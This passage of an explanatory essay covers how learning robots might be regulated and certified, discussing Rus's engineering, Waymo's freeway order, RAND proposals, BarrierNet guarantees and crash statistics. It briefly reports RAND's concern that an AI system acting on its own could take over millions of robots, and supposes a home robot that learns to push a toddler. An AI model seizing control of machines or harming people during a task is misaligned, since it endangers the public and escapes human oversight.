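California's freeway order shows what a legal version of her test could look like, although she doesn't seem to have commented on it. The state judged the same car separately for each setting and let it keep driving on city streets. The restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The order therefore specifies who decides and how the company can regain access to freeways, while Rus's test doesn't cover either.

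Shao came closer than Rus to asking for rules. He compared robots to cars and chainsaws, which people accept because they know where to use them, who may use them and what to do when they fail. He didn't say whether governments or companies should write such rules for robots. Rus uses a similar comparison in her book on robots. In *Robots aren’t magic, but they could give humans ‘superpowers’*, she and Mone call them "very advanced hammers". The chainsaw is the more useful comparison for a regulator because hammers need hardly any rules. But neither tool chooses what to cut or hit, so rules like those about who may use a chainsaw would do little to stop a robot that picks up a watering can from misunderstanding what its owner wants.

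Loosararian said companies should deploy robots "earlier than you probably should", without waiting for a million miles of testing, so long as each robot has a specific task. His company sends robots to inspect power plants, bridges and ships, and he argued that the robots can only learn about such places by working in them. This is persuasive when the customer has agreed to the risk and can check the results, but much less so on a freeway, where the road crew never agreed to take part. Rus told him she might "debate" his point, because humanoids can't yet deliver what people expect of them.

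The most detailed proposals for legal limits come from the research organization RAND. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) want designers to favor specialized robots and governments to ban some combinations of capabilities. A robot would start with only the functions its job requires, and the maker would have to justify each addition. A robot that cares for elderly people might have a weak grip so that it can't pinch them. A robot vacuum could go almost anywhere except places like a military command center. The strictest rule would ban sales to civilians of armed, generally capable robots controlled by artificial general intelligence.

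Rus also expects specialized robots to do more useful work than humanoids for now, because she thinks humanoids are too complex to control reliably. RAND worries mainly that an attacker, or an AI system acting on its own, could take over millions of capable robots at once. Better robot hands will ease Rus's concern but add to RAND's, since a dexterous robot can do more damage if it is taken over. A humanoid reliable enough for Rus could therefore be the kind that RAND wants governments to restrict.

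They also differ on computing power. Rus wants robots to carry their own AI, but Vermeer and colleagues list powerful onboard computers among the features that make a hijacked robot dangerous. A port truck could satisfy both with a small chip that runs little more than a driving model. A household humanoid that cooks, cleans and holds a conversation would probably need a much more powerful computer. RAND's researchers concede that nearly all such restrictions, if not all, would have an economic cost, and they would usually set limits according to where a robot works.

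## What testing and certification of a learning robot would have to show

At the Davos panel in January 2026, a physics student asked Rus how conscious robots could become. She replied that people don't fully understand what makes humans conscious. She then said engineers have to be able to answer, about their systems, "when do they work? When do they not work?", according to the Digital Watch transcript. They also have to know how uncertain the systems' predictions are. Rus wasn't discussing regulation, but anyone deciding whether to approve a robot needs the same information.

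Rus has said very little about certification itself. In *The Machines from Our Future* (2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, she repeated the Defense Innovation Board's principle that an AI system should have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use" and that its developers should test and assure its safety. She also wrote that people should rule out some technologies and applications, but didn't name any. In the Boston Globe she hoped for machine learning that could be certified, but she doesn't seem to have said who should issue a certificate or what a robot would have to do to earn one. Published accounts of *The Heart and the Chip*, her robot book with Mone, don't mention a proposal either. The implications of her questions for a certifier therefore have to be inferred from her engineering.

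### Evidence for each of her questions

The manufacturer of a robot cart that carries linen around a hospital, for example, would have to show when the cart works by specifying where it may operate, how fast, with how heavy a load and in how crowded a corridor. The certifier would then test it under those conditions, preferably in a building the manufacturer had never seen, because a developer can tune a robot to pass a familiar course.

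The manufacturer would show when the cart doesn't work by listing the conditions that defeat it, such as glass doors or wet floors, and demonstrating what it does in each. A cart that stops and calls a porter when sunlight blinds its camera has failed to deliver the linen, but it may still be safe. Similarly, Shao said on the Davos panel that a robot needs to distinguish what is normal from what isn't, so that it can fall back on something else, such as a human operator. The conditions nobody listed are the difficult ones. A certifier could add a few unexpected ones, such as a mirror or a patient lying on the floor, and count how often the cart carries on regardless.

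A certifier can check the software's stated confidence by comparing it with how often the software is right. Suppose the cart's software reports 99% confidence that the way ahead is clear on 10,000 occasions. If that figure is accurate, something will be in the way about 100 times. If the certifier finds 600 obstructions, the software is overconfident. The certifier also has to check different conditions separately, because an accurate average can hide overconfidence in some of them. The software could be wrong 50 times in 9,000 daytime checks and 50 times in 1,000 checks at night, an error rate of 1% overall but 5% at night.

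Even if the software's 99% confidence is accurate, it may not be good enough, since a cart that moved every time at that level would hit something 100 times in 10,000. Somebody has to decide how confident the software must be before the cart moves. Rus wants engineers to build more of this "uncertainty understanding" into robots, and her company Themis AI sells software for it, but she hasn't suggested a threshold.

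### The car with 19 neurons

Rus's main technical example of a system that people can understand is a liquid network that steers a car. Liquid networks began with Ramin Hasani's 2020 doctoral thesis in Vienna, which Rus helped supervise, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. Safety was part of the motive for developing them. In her 2022 essay, Rus complained that ordinary deep-learning systems are black boxes, which makes it hard to anticipate how a rare input could cause a catastrophe.

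Lechner, Hasani, Rus and colleagues described the car in *Neural Circuit Policies Enable Auditable Autonomy* (2020). A convolutional network, a stack of layers that picks out visual features such as edges, reduces the camera image to 32 numbers, which feed the 19 neurons. Twelve are interneurons, six are command neurons and one is a motor neuron that produces the steering command, according to *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (2024), a later study that used the same layout.

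In the standard form, each liquid neuron's activity x follows the differential equation dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA, where τ and A are fixed after training and f depends on the neuron's inputs and current activity. A larger f makes the neuron respond faster. If τ is one second, the neuron responds over about a second when f is zero, but over a fifth of a second when f is 4 per second. This is what Rus means when she says in Nautilus' *Researchers Discover a More Flexible Approach to Machine Learning* that the networks can "change their underlying equations".

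Rus usually contrasts the 19 neurons with a much larger conventional network, which she put at more than 100,000 nodes in the 2022 essay and at tens of thousands of neurons in her July 2025 talk. The comparison favors the liquid network, because the larger number covers a whole system from camera to steering wheel, while the 19 leaves out the layers that process the image. The 2020 system had about 75,000 trainable parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in total. The 19-neuron circuit in the 2024 study had 1,833, which would be about 2.4% of that total. If the image layers fail to separate a gray truck from a gray sky, the 19 neurons never receive that information, no matter how well an engineer understands them.

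Rus's other evidence is a pair of attention maps, which highlight the parts of the camera image that most affect the steering. In the talk, she showed that the conventional network relied mainly on bushes and trees beside the road, while the liquid network relied on the horizon and the edges of the road, as human drivers do. A car that steers by the bushes will probably have trouble on a street without any, and an engineer can use the map to spot the problem before the car is driven there.

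But a good map doesn't prove that the car is safe. It shows which pixels mattered but not whether the car responded to them correctly, so a car could rely on the right bend in the road and still turn too late. It also describes only the images tested. A map concentrated on the horizon might even be a bad sign when a child is about to step out between two parked cars.

A network with few neurons can still be hard to interpret. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), which Rus co-wrote, warns that a network may spread one behavior across many entangled neurons. *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026) tested this in a driving simulator with networks that each had 19 neurons but used different types of neuron. The researchers measured how closely each neuron's activity followed the shape of the road. Several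 types, including the widely used LSTM and GRU, had "somewhat scattered activity", so how easily people can interpret a network depends on the type of neuron as well as the number.

Performance under disturbance is better evidence for a certifier. *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* reports that the 19-neuron network was more robust than a purely convolutional network and two 64-neuron alternatives. But the network, Rus's best-known example, only had to stay in the lane, which by her own account is the easier part of driving. She told Automated in 2026 that it's "not so difficult to get a car to steer on an empty road" and that the big challenge is the messiness of the world.

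### From summer to fall

Rus's other demonstration, which she described in the July 2025 talk, tested models in changed surroundings. Her group trained several models to find objects in the woods in summer, and all of them learned the task. When the group tried them again in the fall, the new background confused the conventional model, but the liquid network still found the objects, according to Digital Watch.

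The demonstration closely matches a drone study by Chahine, Hasani and colleagues, *Robust Flight Navigation Out of Distribution with Liquid Neural Networks* (2023). They trained networks on flights by a human pilot and then had drones fly to targets in conditions that differed from the training data. According to an IEEE Spectrum article, *"Liquid" Neural Network Adapts on the Go*, the liquid networks "edged out" other AI systems, a smaller win than Rus's description suggests.

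This is the right sort of test, because it introduces a change the developer didn't train for and measures the results. A certifier would want many more changes, such as fog, low sun, a wet lens and a half-hidden target, and would choose them without telling the manufacturer. It would also need failure rates. Rus told the summit that liquid networks did 123% better than transformers, the design behind most chatbots, at modeling the physical world. That figure would be of little use to a certifier, because a model can beat its rivals by a wide margin and still fail too often to fly near people.

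### A mathematical guarantee

Tests sample only some of the situations a robot might meet, while a proof covers all of them if its assumptions hold. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021), with Rus as senior author, adds a final layer to a neural network to enforce a safety rule. The rest of the network outputs an initial command, such as how hard to accelerate, and the final layer solves a small optimization problem to find the closest command that obeys the rule.

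In the simplest case, let h be the distance to an obstacle minus the smallest distance allowed. The rule is dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive number. The robot's maximum approach speed falls as it gets closer and reaches zero at the minimum distance.

Suppose a car is 20 meters from a stationary obstacle and must stay at least 5 meters away, so h is 15 meters. If α is 0.5 per second, the car may close the gap at no more than 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 meters per second. At 10 meters from the obstacle the limit is 2.5 meters per second, and at 5 meters it is zero.

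A small α makes the car drive slower than it safely could, and a large one lets it brake late. Engineers using older methods usually had to pick one setting, which often made robots too cautious. BarrierNet learns to adjust the strictness to the surroundings and, in theory, still keeps the guarantee.

Xiao and colleagues tested this only in simulation. In one experiment, they trained ordinary networks and BarrierNets to steer around an obstacle with a radius of 6 meters, then made the obstacle bigger. The ordinary network hit it, while the BarrierNet went around. In another, cars merging from two roads had to keep a gap of 1.8 seconds. Ordinary networks sometimes broke this rule. BarrierNets followed it when they learned from a cautious controller, but let the gap fall slightly below 1.8 seconds when they learned from one that drove right at the limit. This can happen because the layer enforces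 the rule only at separate moments, and the gap can shrink below the limit between them. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that engineers must fix the number of safety rules during training, which is awkward on a street where the number of pedestrians keeps changing.

The proof also assumes that the software has an accurate model of how the car moves. The car in the example, traveling at 7.5 meters per second, has to brake at up to 3.75 meters per second squared to stay within the rule, which is easy on a dry road. On ice it might brake at only 1 meter per second squared, and would then need about 28 meters to stop when the obstacle is 20 meters away.

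The sensors have to be accurate as well. If a sensor always adds 5 meters to the distance, the car can creep forward until it touches the obstacle while the software still calculates a 5-meter gap. If the sensor misses the obstacle, the software cannot calculate h for it.

A certifier given such a proof should therefore spend most of its time on the assumptions. It could measure the worst sensor error, test the brakes on the slipperiest surface the manufacturer allows, and count how often the perception software misses a person. This is a lot of work, but more manageable than testing every possible approach to every possible obstacle.

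### Counting miles

Road statistics can reveal hazards that nobody thought to include in a proof, but collecting them takes an enormous amount of driving. If fatal crashes happen at random at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles, about the rate at which people died on US roads in 2013. Its cars would have to drive so many miles without a fatal crash that cars with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. That gives n = −ln(0.05)/r, or about 275 million miles.

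Kalra and Paddock published this calculation for RAND in *Driving to Safety* (2016). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover the distance. If the fleet had one fatal crash in that time, the company would need to drive about 435 million miles instead.

Waymo's 271 million miles come close to the lower total, but the company has changed its software along the way, so no single version has driven that far. Rates of more common events can be tested with much less driving. Waymo's figures imply about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, and a company could show that its rate was lower by driving about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. Injury statistics can therefore give a regulator useful evidence years before death statistics can.

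Home robots would need a different unit, such as hours near people. To show with 95% confidence that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours, a company would need about 3 million hours without a serious injury. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would accumulate those hours in about a year. That is feasible, but the company would have to put robots in a thousand homes before anyone knew whether they met the standard. The result also might not apply to homes with more stairs or smaller children.

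### Robots that change after approval

All of this evidence describes the robot as it was when tested. But Rus presents adaptation after training as one of the main strengths of her group's models. She told the Davos audience that today's models are "frozen after training" and can't keep learning once deployed, while her group's models keep adapting to the inputs they receive.

In a standard liquid network, the speed of the neurons' response changes but the trained parameters stay the same. A certifier can therefore record which version it tested, and should get the same output if it replays the same camera footage from the same starting point. The certifier has to test long sequences as well as single images, because the network's response depends on what came before. The fixed parameters would also help a manufacturer argue that its network isn't "self-evolving" under the EU's machinery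 rules, unless it had advertised the robot as continually adapting.

A robot that changes its parameters while it works is much harder to certify. Suppose a household robot learns that the family lets it nudge the dog out of the way, and then does the same to a toddler. The certifier never tested that behavior because the robot hadn't learned it yet. After a few months, the robots in a thousand homes could each be running a slightly different model.

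A regulator could require manufacturers to freeze the robot's parameters and submit each update for approval, which would be slow and could delay safety fixes. It could also approve a range of changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration already does for some AI software in medical devices. Or it could let the robot learn freely but require a fixed safety layer between the learned commands and the motors. BarrierNet suggests how such a layer might work, but the network learns how strict the layer is, so a certifier would want to lock that strictness or at least limit it.

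### One-time approval or continuous monitoring

*Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed argument that governments should require testing and certification of physical AI. It is a position paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and Rus was not an author. The preprint version, *Embodied AI* (2025), proposes that each system should have a document stating how its developers trained it, how it performed on safety tests and where it may operate. Governments could then ban its use anywhere else, and audit manufacturers to check that the documents are accurate. The requirements would depend on the risk, so a toy would face easier tests than a driverless limousine.

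Perlo and colleagues explain that certifying learning robots would be difficult now because there are few good safety benchmarks for physical AI, and consumer-safety laboratories mostly test things like materials and locks. They think it is unrealistic to expect those laboratories to evaluate a learning robot. If a government made certification compulsory before better tests existed, certifiers might end up checking a robot's paperwork rather than its safety.

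Shao's remark at Davos in 2026 about detecting abnormal situations suggests that robots should be monitored continuously. If a robot can recognize that something is wrong and call for help, its operator can deal with some problems that no test predicted. Waymo's experience that year also supports monitoring. Its cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after the company had installed a fix, so a certificate based on that fix would have been wrong within months. Regulators learned of the problem because they could see what the cars were doing on the road.

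Monitoring exposes the public to the robot while the evidence comes in. That may be acceptable for a slow, light cart. A robot that lifts patients could kill someone the first time it fails, so its manufacturer should have to show beforehand that the robot can detect a bad grip and lower the patient safely. Tests before approval can catch common and severe failures, but only monitoring a large fleet is likely to reveal the very rare ones.

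Perlo and colleagues also support monitoring, but complain that the current rules for it are vague. The EU's machinery rules require manufacturers to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, while the AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. The machinery rules also require that it always be possible to correct a machine, but don't make clear whether this means stopping it immediately or updating its software later. It is also unsettled whether the owner, the manufacturer or the government should do the monitoring. The choice matters most when the data suggest a safety problem, because a manufacturer that monitors its own robots also has to decide whether to take them off the market.
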